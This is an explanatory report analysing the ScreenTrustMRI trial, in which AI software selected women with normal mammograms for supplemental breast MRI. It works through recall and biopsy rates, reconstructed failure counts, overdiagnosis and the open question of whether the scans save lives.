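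The contrast series lasts six minutes because the speed of uptake helps distinguish cancers from harmless lumps. Many cancers brighten within a minute or two of the injection and then fade as the agent leaks back out, while harmless lumps more often keep getting brighter. A computer flattens the slices into one overall picture by keeping only the brightest point along each line through the breast. A small bright tumour then stands out before anyone looks through the separate slices.

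Two radiologists read the scans and discussed any marked disagreement. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion from 1 (nothing found) to 5 (highly suggestive of cancer). If a woman had several findings, they based her assessment on the most suspicious one.

The process ended there for women with BI-RADS 1 or 2, where 2 means a harmless finding. The hospital sent them a "healthy letter", as the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva calls it. Women with BI-RADS 3 (probably benign), 4 (suspicious) or 5 came back for a second-look ultrasound. The radiologist knew from the MRI where to look, which made a small lump easier to find than in an ordinary ultrasound. If the lump was visible, the radiologist could use the ultrasound to guide the needle while taking a sample for the pathologist.

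About a third of the findings did not show up on ultrasound. For such findings rated BI-RADS 4 or 5, the hospital arranged an MRI-guided biopsy, which is slower and requires another contrast injection. For those rated BI-RADS 3, it scheduled repeat MRI scans after 6, 12 and 24 months. Radiologists in many countries would go straight to repeat scans for a BI-RADS 3 finding, but in Sweden they commonly try to biopsy it first. The trial followed the Swedish practice, which led to more biopsies.

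### Recalls, biopsies and cancers

Of the 559 women scanned, 464 (83 percent) had scans rated BI-RADS 1 or 2. The radiologists recalled the other 95 (17 percent) and took biopsies from 71 (12.7 percent), 62 of them guided by ultrasound and 9 by MRI. Pathologists found cancer in 36 women.

| BI-RADS | Women | Cancer | Benign biopsy | Unresolved | Cancer as share of recalls | Cancer as share of biopsies |
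|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 54 | 7 | 24 | 23 | 13.0% | 22.6% |
| 4 | 27 | 17 | 9 | 1 | 63.0% | 65.4% |
| 5 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| All recalled | 95 | 36 | 35 | 24 | 37.9% | 50.7% |

The cancer detection rate was 64.4 per 1,000 scans, or one cancer for every 15 or 16 women scanned. Screening mammography finds about 5 per 1,000, and MRI found 16.5 per 1,000 in the DENSE trial, which selected women by breast density. Among all women offered a scan, including those who never had one, the rate was 54 per 1,000.

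The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 46.8 to 88.1 per 1,000, or 26 to 49 cancers in a group of this size. Even the low end is about nine times the rate for mammography and close to the rate of about 50 per 1,000 at which MRI would match mammography's cost per cancer detected. The interval accounts for chance, but not for differences between the volunteers and other flagged women or between radiologists.

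### What a positive scan meant

The last two columns of the table give positive predictive values. Cancer was diagnosed in 37.9 percent of the women whom the radiologists recalled and in 50.7 percent of those who had a biopsy. The values rise steeply with the BI-RADS assessment, as they should, but the value for BI-RADS 5 comes from only 14 women and has a confidence interval of 53.5 to 96.9 percent.

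Surprisingly, 13 percent of the findings that the radiologists thought were probably benign (BI-RADS 3) turned out to be cancer. In mammography, that figure should be below 2 percent. Salim and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the two radiologists were not fully calibrated, but they add that nobody has firmly established which MRI features would keep the risk below 2 percent. The selection of women probably contributed too, because a faint spot is more likely to be cancer in a group where at least 1 woman in 16 has cancer.

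Biopsies of BI-RADS 3 findings accounted for 24 of the 35 benign results and 7 of the 36 cancers. If the radiologists had biopsied only BI-RADS 4 and 5 findings, 29 of 40 biopsies (73 percent) would have shown cancer, but seven women would have waited at least six months longer for a diagnosis. One of the seven had the most extensive cancer in the trial, with invasive and in situ disease across 85 mm of the breast.

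Positive predictive values also depend heavily on how common cancer is among the women scanned. The radiologists recalled 59 (11 percent) of the 523 women who had no cancer diagnosis. At the same false-alarm rate in a group with a quarter as many cancers (16 per 1,000), only about 13 percent of recalls would have led to a cancer diagnosis. The high value of 37.9 percent is therefore due more to how the women were selected than to unusually accurate reading.

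These values also don't show how many cancers the MRI scans missed. The 464 women with BI-RADS 1 or 2 had no biopsies, so any missed cancers among them could be found only during the follow-up.

### The burden on women without cancer

The radiologists took about one benign biopsy for every cancer they found. A needle biopsy is a minor procedure under local anaesthetic, and its usual physical effects are soreness and bruising. But these women had recently learned that their mammogram was normal, then that they were at high risk, and then that a scan had found something, and they still had to wait for the pathologist's result.

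The 24 women with unresolved findings were offered up to three more scans over two years, and two declined. Twenty-three had BI-RADS 3 findings that the radiologists could not locate on ultrasound. The other had a BI-RADS 4 finding that they could not locate on ultrasound or during an attempted MRI-guided biopsy.

Salim and colleagues classed these 24 findings as incomplete rather than benign, but calculated both the detection rate and the share of recalls with cancer as if none of them was cancer. Each cancer found in the repeat scans would add 1.8 per 1,000 to the detection rate and about one percentage point to the 37.9 percent share. There may be few, because most of the findings already looked probably benign. The last repeat scans were due around July 2025, so the researchers should know how many cancers there were. Neither Gudmundsson nor Hall gives the number in reporting the final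 results, and Strand's April 2026 report to the breast cancer association doesn't either.

The scan is also more demanding than a mammogram. The woman lies face down and still in a narrow, noisy tunnel, with a needle in her arm for the gadolinium contrast agent. Serious allergic reactions to gadolinium agents are rare. Traces of the metal can remain in the body, although researchers have not shown that these traces harm people with healthy kidneys. In a 2025 review, Strand lists extra visits and false positives as the main burdens of supplemental imaging for women, and cost as the main burden for the health service.

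### The 36 cancers

Surgeons had operated on 35 of the 36 women by the time of the interim paper, and the other was having drug treatment before surgery. The largest lesion in each specimen had a median size of 13 mm, and the middle half measured between 8 and 17 mm. That median is below the Stockholm averages for screen-detected and interval cancers, but the comparison slightly favours MRI, because a few large tumours raise an average much more than they raise a median.

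Pathologists also measured the total extent of each cancer, including every separate tumour in the breast and any in situ cancer around them. The median was 15 mm and the range 7 to 85 mm. Thirteen cancers extended over more than 20 mm, which the paper equates with stage 2 or higher. That is doubtful, because doctors normally stage a breast cancer by its largest invasive tumour, and only about a quarter of the largest lesions measured 17 mm or more. Strand's review shows the scan of a 70-year-old woman who had several tumours spread over 68 mm, but the largest was 12 mm. Total extent still matters because it affects how much of the breast the surgeon has to remove.

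Six of the cancers were lobular. This type tends to grow in thin strands without forming a distinct lump, so it is hard to see on a mammogram. Salim and colleagues illustrate four cases, two of which were invasive lobular cancers. One of these two women had several tumours across 50 mm of a breast, although radiologists had just read her mammogram as normal.

Five of the cancers were in situ only, 22 had both invasive and in situ parts, and 8 were purely invasive. The small number of purely in situ cancers is somewhat reassuring about overdiagnosis, though an invasive cancer can also grow too slowly to cause harm. Salim and colleagues suggest that both the software and the scanner may have favoured invasive cancers.

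Three of the 36 women (8 percent) had cancer in their lymph nodes, but surgeons had removed nodes for examination from only 22 of the 36.

Most of the tumours did not look especially aggressive. Of the 36, 33 had hormone receptors, so hormone-blocking drugs can treat them. The other three had neither these receptors nor HER2, the target of another group of drugs. Pathologists graded 35 surgical specimens by how abnormal the cells looked, and gave 27 the middle grade and 5 the highest. Interval cancers tend to look more aggressive, so many of the 36 would probably not have become interval cancers.

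Breast density was a poor predictor of cancer among the flagged women. The radiologists also judged the amount of glandular tissue on each MRI scan, using categories that correspond to the density grades. Only 5 of the 36 cancers were in breasts with extreme amounts of glandular tissue, while 18 were in breasts with scattered patches. The second figure probably overstates how many cancers were in women with low-density mammograms. On MRI, 37 percent of the scanned women were in the scattered category, but only 9 percent of all flagged women had grade B mammograms, so the cutoffs evidently differed between the two methods.

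Healthy tissue that takes up a lot of contrast agent could in principle hide a tumour on MRI, as dense tissue does on a mammogram. The scans found 31 cancers in the 404 women whose healthy tissue showed minimal or mild uptake (77 per 1,000) and 5 in the 148 with moderate or marked uptake (34 per 1,000). With so few cancers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Several of the 36 cancers already met the trial's criteria for late detection when MRI found them. Three had reached the lymph nodes, and the size distribution implies that at least four, possibly including some or all of those three, were invasive tumours over 15 mm. The final rate of 4.8 early detection failures per 1,000 corresponds to only about 3 of the 663 women in the MRI group, so the final analysis seems to have left out at least some of the cancers that the supplemental MRI found.

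### Why a first scan finds more

In July 2024, Strand said it was probably valuable to find these cancers "now, and not two years later", according to AuntMinnie's *AI increases breast MRI's cancer detection 4-fold*. But it is uncertain how many of the 36 would otherwise have been detected within two years.

In a rough calculation, Salim and colleagues treat the 559 women scanned as the top 6.9 percent of a hypothetical 8,101 women with normal mammograms. At Swedish rates, those 8,101 would have about 57 cancers, 16 of them interval cancers and 41 found at the next screen. The 36 cancers found by MRI equal 63 percent of that total.

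MRI may have found fewer than 63 percent of those future cancers. In the test on old mammograms, only a third of the cancers diagnosed within three years were in the top 8 percent of scores, and a third of 57 is 19. Unless the software did nearly twice as well in the trial, many of the other 17 cancers MRI found were extra. Some may reflect a higher risk among the volunteers. Others were probably slow-growing tumours that mammography would have found only after several more years, or never.

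Such tumours accumulate in women who have never had MRI, so a first scan finds several years' worth at once. Suppose that each year 15 in every 1,000 flagged women develop a tumour large enough for MRI to detect, and that without MRI it would stay hidden for four years. At any time, 60 per 1,000 would have a hidden tumour, and a perfect first scan would find them all. A second scan two years later could find only the 30 per 1,000 that had appeared since the first.

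Salim and colleagues expect the detection rate to fall in this way, and large tumours to become rarer, because tumours found in later rounds will have had less time to grow. False alarms should also become less common once radiologists have an earlier MRI for comparison. Without one, they cannot tell a harmless lump that has been there for years from a new one.

In a screening programme, the fall in yield would depend on how many of the same women the software flagged each time. Inherent risk and breast density change slowly, so a woman with high scores for both would often qualify again two years after a clear scan, when she would be less likely to have a hidden tumour. Women flagged for the first time would still include some with tumours that earlier mammograms had missed. The trial gave each woman only one supplemental scan, so it did not measure how much the yield falls.

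## What happened over 27 months

The 36 cancers show that MRI can find tumours after a normal mammogram. To learn whether the scans also prevented late diagnoses, the researchers followed both groups for 27 months and counted early detection failures.

### What counts as a failure

An early detection failure is an interval cancer of any size, an invasive cancer over 15 mm, or a cancer that has reached the lymph nodes. In situ cancer around an invasive tumour does not count towards the 15 mm. The table applies these rules to five invented invasive cancers.

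| Cancer | How doctors find it | Failure? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 mm, no spread | The woman reports a lump after 14 months | Yes |
| 12 mm, no spread | Next mammogram | No |
| 12 mm, in a lymph node | Next mammogram | Yes |
| 18 mm, no spread | Next mammogram | Yes |
| 18 mm, in a lymph node | Supplemental MRI | No |

The trial counts only the first woman, although the last is worse off, because its registration excludes any cancer found by the first mammogram or the supplemental MRI.

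The follow-up had to include the next mammogram so that a 30 mm tumour found then would count. That mammogram was due after about 24 months. The other three months left time for late appointments, biopsies and surgery, after which pathologists can measure the tumour and examine the lymph nodes. If a woman postponed her mammogram by half a year, it would fall outside the follow-up, but this could happen in either group.

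The outcome has had three names. It was registered as "significantly delayed" detection. Salim and colleagues called it "advanced breast cancer" in 2024, noting that the protocol used the word "delayed", and it is called "early detection failure" in the final results. "Advanced" is misleading because a 9 mm interval cancer that has not spread is an early-stage cancer.

The 2024 paper is also inconsistent about the size limit. Its abstract and main text give 15 mm, but one passage in the methods section gives 2 cm. The researchers did not choose the limit after seeing the results, which would have let them pick whichever one favoured MRI. The October 2023 version of the registry entry, which the website Syfrah reproduces, already gives 15 mm, and the follow-up ran until the summer of 2025.

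### The result

In the control group, 26.1 per 1,000 women had an early detection failure, compared with 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group. The MRI group's rate was 82 percent lower, a difference of 21.3 per 1,000, so the hospital had to offer MRI to about 47 flagged women to avoid one failure.

Since 84 percent of the women offered a scan had one, 47 offers meant about 40 scans. At the rates in the interim paper, those 40 scans led to about seven recalls and five biopsies, and half of the biopsies found no cancer.

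Most of the difference came from interval cancers. Hall reports 19.4 fewer of them per 1,000 women who had MRI.

Among the women the software classed as low risk, just under 3 per 1,000 had a late-found cancer, according to Gudmundsson. The rate in the control group was about nine times as high, which is good evidence that the software picked out women whose mammograms had missed something. The comparison is not randomised, though. The women in the control group were volunteers who probably knew the software had flagged them, while the low-risk women were everyone else in the screening programme.

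The low-risk group had a low rate of late-found cancers, but it was so large that many women in it still had one. If "low risk" means all 55,255 women who were not flagged, the number was about 160. If all 4,555 flagged women had gone without MRI and fared like the control group, about 119 of them would have had a cancer found late. The flagged women, under 8 percent of the total, would then have accounted for about 43 percent of the late-found cancers, with the rest among women the software did not flag.

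### Twenty women

Hall and Gudmundsson give rates rather than numbers of women. In the control group of 652 women, only 17 failures would produce the rate of 26.1 per 1,000.

The MRI group's rate of 4.8 per 1,000 is harder to reproduce. Among all 663 women, three failures would give a rate of 4.5 and four would give 6.0. Among the 559 women scanned, two failures would give 3.6 and three would give 5.4. Three failures would give 4.8 if the researchers divided by a number between 619 and 631, and excluding the 36 women whose cancers MRI found leaves 627. The researchers therefore probably excluded those 36 women. Loss to follow-up is a less likely explanation, because the control group's rate fits only if that group lost at most one woman. A rate estimated with a statistical model could also differ slightly from a simple proportion.

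The main result seems to depend on 20 women, 17 in one group and 3 in the other. If MRI made no difference, each failure would be about equally likely to occur in either group, like a coin toss. Twenty coin tosses split 17 to 3, or more unevenly, about once in 400 attempts, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole difference.

Chance could easily account for part of the difference. A rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated here from the reconstructed counts, runs from 8 to 37 fewer failures per 1,000 women. The number of women offered MRI for each failure avoided could therefore be anywhere from 27 to about 125. The relative reduction could be anywhere from 38 to 95 percent. This calculation assumes that the counts are right and that one woman's outcome does not affect another's. It covers only chance, not any bias from women knowing which group they were in.

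The "fivefold" reduction in the news reports is especially sensitive to small changes in the number of failures in the MRI group, which was three. With two failures the reduction would have been eightfold, and with five it would have been just over threefold.

### Offered MRI or scanned?

Hall says the lower rate is for women who "had" supplemental MRI. Gudmundsson, whose article is based on Karolinska Institutet's news item, and Хусаинов say it is for women who were offered it. These groups differ because 104 women in the MRI group never had the scan.

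The arithmetic supports Gudmundsson and Хусаинов. No whole number of failures among the 559 scanned women gives 4.8 per 1,000, and a group of at least 619 women must include some who missed the scan. The main comparison therefore appears to group women by whether they were offered a scan, which keeps the benefit of randomisation.

The reduction of 19.4 interval cancers per 1,000 seems to come from a different analysis. It fits 15 interval cancers among the 652 control women and 2 among the 559 scanned women, but no plausible pair of counts fits it with 663 or 627 women in the MRI group. Hall also compares it with a reduction of 4.1 per 1,000 in the Dutch DENSE trial. When the DENSE groups are compared by invitation, the reduction is only 2.5 per 1,000, from 5.0 to 2.5, according to The ASCO Post's *How Effective Is Supplemental MRI Screening for Women With Extremely Dense Breasts*, so the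 4.1 is probably also a figure for women who were scanned.

Comparing women by whether they had the MRI scan is less fair than comparing them by whether they were offered one, but here the choice hardly changes the size of the reduction. Based on the reconstructed counts, the reduction in interval cancers would be between 18 and 20 per 1,000 when women are compared by offer.

The 104 unscanned women are another reason to think the MRI group was somewhat lucky. The scan could not help them, so at the control group's rate about 2.7 of them would have had a failure. Those failures alone would have given the whole group a rate of about 4 per 1,000, even if MRI had prevented every failure among the women who were scanned. The actual rate was barely higher. Either MRI prevented nearly every failure it could have, the women who stayed away had fewer cancers than average, or chance lowered the rate.

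A second trial might well find a smaller effect. If MRI prevented 80 percent of failures among the women scanned, and as many women missed the scan as in this trial, the MRI group would have about 8.5 failures per 1,000. The reduction would still be large, at 67 percent instead of 82.

### What happened to the cancers found by MRI

At least four of the 36 cancers were invasive tumours over 15 mm when MRI found them, but the rate of 4.8 per 1,000 corresponds to only about three failures. The researchers therefore seem not to have counted cancers found by MRI in that rate.

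The registration, as copied on the website Trials.co, confirms this plan. Cancer detected at the initial mammogram or MRI "shall not be included" in the main outcome, and cancers found by MRI are listed as a separate, secondary outcome. It is an inference that the final analysis followed this rule, but the rate of 4.8 is hard to explain otherwise.

The trial needed a rule like this because a cancer that MRI finds a few weeks after a normal mammogram is, strictly speaking, diagnosed between two screens. Without an exception, all 36 would have counted as interval cancers. The MRI group would have had 39 failures, or 59 per 1,000, and MRI would have appeared to more than double the number of late-found cancers, even though it had found 36 of the 39 early.

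But the rule also removes cancers that were already large or had already spread when MRI found them. The researchers could instead have ignored the interval cancer condition for these 36 women and kept the other two conditions.

| How the 36 cancers are treated | Failures in the MRI group | Per 1,000 women offered MRI |
|---|---|---|
| None counted | 3 | 4.5 |
| The four large tumours implied by the interim sizes | 7 | 10.6 |
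| Nine large tumours and three smaller ones with spread | 15 | 22.6 |
| All counted as interval cancers | 39 | 58.8 |

These calculations from the interim paper all use the full 663 women, which is why the first row gives 4.5. The third row assumes that all of the roughly nine tumours measuring 17 mm or more were invasive, and that the three cancers that had spread were not among them. The true number of cancers that were large or had spread could be slightly higher still, because the paper does not report how many tumours measured 16 mm.

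With seven failures, the MRI group would still have done better than the control group, but the rough confidence interval for the difference would run from 1 to 32 per 1,000. With 15, the difference would almost disappear. The size of the main result therefore depends heavily on this rule.

The rule is nonetheless defensible. Suppose two women, one in each group, have identical 18 mm tumours that their mammograms missed. MRI finds the first woman's tumour within weeks. The second woman's tumour keeps growing. She counts as a failure if it causes a lump or appears on the next mammogram, but as healthy if dense tissue hides it again and she has no symptoms. The researchers did not scan the control group at the end of the trial, so they could not have found such tumours. Counting the first woman's cancer as a failure would therefore penalise MRI for finding a tumour that could go undetected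 in the control group.

Counting neither woman in that case is fairer, but it means the trial measured how often a cancer was found late after the extra scan could have found it, not how many women in each group ended up with a large cancer or one that had spread. A woman whose MRI revealed cancer in a lymph node may have gained several months, but the scan came too late to prevent the spread.

The researchers should also be able to make that second comparison, because the registration's secondary outcomes include tumour size and lymph node status for every breast cancer diagnosed within 27 months, which would include those found by MRI. If fewer cancers in total had spread in the MRI group, the case for scanning would be much stronger. Similar totals would not show that MRI had failed, because some of the control group's tumours could still be undetected.

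A similar but smaller problem is how to count cancers found at the repeat scans of the 24 women with unresolved findings. The registration defines a cancer as found by MRI if doctors diagnose it within two months of the first scan. Under a literal reading, a cancer found at a six-month repeat scan would be an interval cancer and hence a failure. DENSE counted such cancers as found by MRI, and the Karolinska researchers may have done the same. A total as low as 619 would allow for up to eight of them beyond the original 36.

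### An unexpectedly high rate without MRI

Fredrik Strand told Karolinska Institutet that the team had not expected such a dramatic effect. The high rate in the control group is as surprising as the low rate in the MRI group.

In the test on old mammograms, the top 8 percent of scores included 41 interval cancers among about 5,200 examinations, or about 8 per 1,000. At that rate, the control group should have had about five interval cancers. But it must have had at least 13 among its 652 women, because its rate could not have been lower than the reduction of 19.4 per 1,000. Chance alone would rarely produce 13 when about five are expected, and the reconstructed count is 15.

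Salim and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the volunteers may have had a higher risk of breast cancer than other flagged women, in which case the extra cancers were real.

Women in the control group may also have checked their breasts more often because they knew they had been flagged, and so found small tumours before their next mammogram. A cancer found through a scan that a woman paid for herself would also count as an interval cancer under the registered definition, unless the researchers made an exception.

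The sizes of the control group's interval cancers would help distinguish these explanations. Many small tumours without spread would suggest vigilance, while large ones would suggest that the women had been at real risk of a late diagnosis.

The answer affects how many women a hospital would have to invite. If flagged women outside a trial had 15 failures per 1,000 without MRI, and offering a scan still prevented 82 percent of them, the offer would prevent about 12 failures per 1,000 women. A hospital would then have to invite about 81 women to prevent one failure, instead of 47.

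### More cancers found than failures avoided

The 663 women in the MRI group would have had about 17 failures at the control group's rate. They had about three, so the offer of MRI avoided roughly 14. Yet the scans found 36 cancers, about 2.5 for each failure avoided.

The other 22 or so cancers would not have counted as failures within 27 months even without MRI. The next mammogram would have found some of them while they were still small and had not spread, so MRI brought those diagnoses forward by up to two years. Others would have stayed undetected until after the follow-up ended.

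The split between 14 and 22 is approximate. The confidence interval for the main result runs from about 5 to 24 avoided failures, which would leave between 12 and 31 of the cancers unaccounted for. The total number of cancers diagnosed in the control group, including small ones found at the next mammogram, would narrow this range. If that total were close to the MRI group's, most of the 36 would have been diagnosed within 27 months anyway. If it were much lower, MRI would have found many tumours that ordinary screening would have found only years later, if at all.

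## Whether earlier detection will save lives

ScreenTrustMRI counted cancers found late, not deaths. According to Gudmundsson, the researchers stress that only longer follow-up can show whether earlier detection affects mortality. Until then, the claim that these scans save lives is an inference with four steps.

Offering MRI will save lives only if it leads doctors to find cancers they would otherwise have found late, and some of those cancers are dangerous enough to kill. Earlier treatment must also cure some women whom later treatment would not. For the offer to be worthwhile, the lives saved must outweigh the harm to women treated for cancers that would never have troubled them.

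The randomised comparison is good evidence for the first step, since late-found cancers fell from 26.1 to 4.8 per 1,000. The evidence for the other three steps comes mostly from outside the trial.

### When a few months matter

If MRI finds a tumour a year before it would have caused a lump, the earlier diagnosis may not change whether the woman survives. Treatment might have cured her at either date, or tumour cells might already have spread to her bones or liver before the scan, in which case she may die of the cancer anyway. Finding the tumour earlier saves her life mainly if the fatal spread would have happened during that year.

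Most women with late-found cancers survive. In the Welsh series described earlier, ten-year survival was about 9 percentage points lower for interval cancers than for screen-detected ones. If MRI closed that gap for every woman who avoided a late diagnosis, it would prevent about 9 deaths per 100 of these women over ten years. The trial's reduction of 21.3 late-found cancers per 1,000 would then mean about 2 fewer deaths per 1,000 women offered MRI over the same period.

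This figure is too high if women with screen-detected cancers do better partly because screening picks out slow-growing tumours. It is too low if some of the other cancers that MRI found would have become dangerous after the follow-up ended.

### Lead time and overdiagnosis

Lead time is how much earlier a test finds a cancer than doctors would otherwise have found it. Overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death, either because it grows too slowly or because the woman dies of something else first. Pathologists cannot recognise overdiagnosed cancers under the microscope, so researchers can only estimate how common they are by comparing groups.

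The table compares two hypothetical groups of 1,000 women, with 60 hidden tumours in each group. Women in the first group each have one MRI scan, and the scans find all 60 tumours. In the second group, ordinary care finds 30 tumours within 27 months and another 20 by the tenth year. The last 10 are never found. The table leaves out new tumours because they arise equally often in both groups.

| Time since the scan | Found in MRI group | Found in control group | Extra in MRI group |
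|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 27 months | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 years | 60 | 50 | 10 |

At 27 months, the MRI group has 30 more diagnosed cancers than the control group. Twenty are due to lead time and 10 to overdiagnosis, but nobody can yet tell which are which. By ten years, the difference has shrunk to the 10 overdiagnosed cancers.

Suppose that the scan saved nobody, and 15 women in each group died of breast cancer during those ten years. In the MRI group, 45 of 60 patients (75 percent) would have survived the disease, compared with 35 of 50 (70 percent) in the control group. The MRI group's survival rate would be higher only because it included 10 patients whose cancer never put them in danger. Lead time also makes survival look better. A woman who will die at 70 with or without the scan lives ten years after a diagnosis at 60, but only seven after a diagnosis at 63.

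Tumour sizes and stages can mislead in the same way, because extra small cancers lower the average size even if the number of large ones stays the same. A trial avoids these problems by counting bad outcomes per woman randomised instead of per woman diagnosed with cancer. ScreenTrustMRI does this for its main outcome, which is therefore better evidence than the small median size of the tumours MRI found.

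### Fifty-four against twenty-six

MRI found cancer in 54 of every 1,000 women assigned to it, while 26 of every 1,000 women in the control group had a late-found cancer. Small cancers found at the next mammogram and tumours that surface after 27 months account for part of the gap, so it does not mean that half of the cancers found by MRI were overdiagnosed.

Researchers need the total number of cancers in each group over a longer period to tell these explanations apart. Hall and Gudmundsson give only the number found late.

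The trial is well suited to such a comparison because each woman in the MRI group was offered only one supplemental scan, after which both groups returned to ordinary screening. This gives the number of cancers found in the control group a chance to catch up. If the hospital now offered MRI to the control group, radiologists would find those women's hidden tumours too, including the harmless ones, and the totals would converge even if many of the original 36 cancers had been overdiagnosed.

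Repeated MRI makes the totals harder to interpret. For example, an earlier trial by Saadatmand and colleagues (2019) randomised 1,355 high-risk women to screening with MRI or mammography. After an average of 4.3 rounds, MRI had detected 40 cancers and mammography 15, according to the review *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening*. Mammography was finding about 3.5 cancers per round, so the 25 extra cancers equal about seven rounds' worth. Lead time alone seems unlikely to explain a difference that large. Chance and overdiagnosis may both have contributed, and the 15 may not include cancers found between screens.

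### The 63 percent estimate

In the 2024 estimate described earlier, Salim and colleagues compared the 36 cancers with the 57 they expected among 8,101 women. They took the resulting 63 percent as a sign that scanning a small share of women could "pre-emptively detect most cancers."

The estimate assumes that all 36 cancers were among the 57, meaning that each would have been diagnosed without MRI by the end of the next screening round. But the 36 could include tumours that would have gone undiagnosed for five years, or forever, and those would not be among the 57. If MRI had found 70 slow-growing tumours, the same method would have given 123 percent.

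The final results allow a rough check. The hypothetical population of 8,101 women consists of the 559 flagged women and the 7,542 who were not flagged. At the trial's final rates, the flagged women would have had about 15 late-found cancers without MRI, and the others about 22. Those 37 cancers leave 20 of the 57, all small, for the next mammogram to find. If the flagged women also had two fifths of these, matching their share of the late-found cancers, they would have had 8. Their total would then be 23 of the 57, or 40 percent.

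On these figures, MRI could have caught early at most about 40 percent of the cancers expected in the next two years. That is still a large share from scanning 7 percent of the women, and it is close to the third that the software captured when tested on old mammograms. The calculation mixes national rates with rates among the trial's volunteers, so it could easily be off by several cancers.

It also implies that about 13 of the 36 cancers would otherwise have gone undetected during the follow-up period. Some of them probably grow slowly. Pathologists measured Ki-67, a marker of how many cells are dividing, in 30 of the surgical specimens, and it was low in 10, intermediate in 14 and high in 6. But a slow-growing cancer can still kill a woman who would otherwise live for decades, so the 13 cannot all be counted as overdiagnosis.

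Any woman whose cancer was overdiagnosed has probably had demanding treatment that she didn't need. Nearly all the women had surgery, and the usual treatment for most of their cancers also includes at least five years of hormone-blocking drugs.

### Reasons to expect fewer deaths

The best precedent is mammography, which lowered deaths from breast cancer in randomised trials by finding tumours earlier. MRI also finds tumours earlier, but its benefit may be smaller. Drugs have improved since those trials, so doctors can now cure more of the cancers they find late. MRI also follows mammography, which already finds many of the tumours worth finding early.

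Salim and colleagues argue that MRI probably found the 36 cancers at a useful time, because most were invasive and several consisted of more than one tumour.

Most of the late diagnoses that MRI prevented were of interval cancers. *Breast density and risk factors for interval and screen-detected breast cancers* (Johns, Brayley and colleagues, 2026), a British cohort study, notes in its introduction that these tend to have a worse prognosis than screen-detected cancers. An earlier scan can give an aggressive tumour less time to spread, but it cannot make the tumour less aggressive.

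The trial by Saadatmand and colleagues supports the idea that MRI finds invasive cancers while they are still small. The 24 that MRI detected had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 17 mm for the 8 that mammography detected, and had spread to the lymph nodes less often. *The paradox of MRI for breast cancer screening* treats this as evidence of lower mortality, but the median would also have been lower if the MRI group had included extra small cancers. According to another review, *Radiologic imaging and its current importance in breast cancer management*, no randomised study has tested whether MRI reduces deaths from breast cancer.

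Simulations can roughly estimate the benefit, though they depend on assumptions about how tumours grow and respond to treatment. HealthDay's *MRI Supplemental to Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Averts Additional Breast Cancer Deaths* (2026) reports on a simulation of American women with extremely dense breasts. In the simulation, tomosynthesis alone averted 7.4 to 10.5 deaths per 1,000 women at average risk. Adding MRI averted only another 0.1 to 0.8 and led to 22 to 186 more false-positive biopsy recommendations.

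MRI should help the women in ScreenTrustMRI more than women selected for breast density alone, because the software chose the trial's participants for signs of a hidden cancer. *Supplemental Breast MRI to Women with Extremely Dense Breasts* (Tosteson, 2026) concludes from the simulation that the balance of benefit and harm improves when programmes reserve MRI for women with both extremely dense breasts and a raised risk of cancer.

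But a woman with a high risk of cancer can have a low risk of dangerous cancer. *Advanced Versus Invasive Breast Cancer Risk in a Screening Population* compares two American risk models in 756,971 women. One predicts any invasive cancer, and the other predicts cancer that is at stage II or higher at diagnosis. Of the women with a raised risk of invasive cancer, 35 percent had only a low or average risk of advanced cancer. The inherent risk model in AISmartDensity was trained to predict any breast cancer within five years, so it may also give high scores to some women whose cancers would have been easy to cure.

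### More early cancers but no fewer advanced ones

If MRI saves lives by finding cancers before they spread, advanced cancers should become rarer. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, MRI screening of high-risk women detected more early-stage cancers than mammography did but did not reduce the rate of advanced cancers, according to AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026).

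The first half of that result is unsurprising, because a more sensitive test nearly always finds more early cancers. MDedge's *MRI as effective as MRI+mammography for BC screening* (2023) reports that in an earlier study of women with dense breasts, MRI plus mammography detected 4.0 more early-stage cancers per 1,000 examinations than mammography alone. The second half is more worrying, because it is what one would expect if many of the extra early cancers were never going to become advanced, while the fastest-growing tumours still appeared between scans.

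One would also expect this result if there were too few advanced cancers to reveal a benefit. In the American model, a woman has a raised risk of advanced cancer if her chance is at least 0.38 percent over six years. Ten thousand women at exactly that level would have 38 advanced cancers in six years. If MRI prevented a fifth of them, there would be about 30, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The study's researchers evidently did not see the result as a reason to avoid MRI, since they advise women at elevated risk to discuss it with their doctors.

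The finding does not contradict ScreenTrustMRI, because the two studies measured different things. About 15 of the 17 late-found cancers in the control group seem to have been interval cancers, which count as late-found whatever their size. Only about two counted solely because they were large or had spread when mammography found them. The Swedish result is therefore compatible with either a large or a small fall in advanced cancers.

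### What longer follow-up could settle

The trial is far too small to measure an effect on deaths, even with many more years of follow-up. If 10 in every 1,000 flagged women died of breast cancer within ten years without MRI, and 8 in every 1,000 with it, the control group would have about seven deaths and the MRI group about five. That difference would be too small to distinguish from chance.

A trial would need about 35,000 flagged women in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a difference. At the Karolinska trial's rates of flagging and consent, hospitals would have to screen about 2.7 million women to fill both groups.

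Longer follow-up of the 1,315 women could still help show how much overdiagnosis there was. If the control group's total number of cancers catches up with the MRI group's over the next two or three screening rounds, MRI mostly found cancers that would have been diagnosed later anyway. If a large gap remains after ten years, many of the women treated after an MRI probably did not need treatment.

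## Other ways to find the cancers that mammograms miss

ScreenTrustMRI compared an offer of MRI with ordinary screening, so its results don't show whether another approach would have worked as well. A hospital could choose women for MRI by breast density or with different software. It could also use AI while radiologists read the mammograms, so that they miss fewer cancers.

### Selection by density

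Mammography finds 86 to 89 percent of cancers in women with mostly fatty breasts but only 62 to 68 percent in women with extremely dense ones, according to *Breast cancer screening in women with extremely dense breasts*, the European Society of Breast Imaging's 2022 recommendations.

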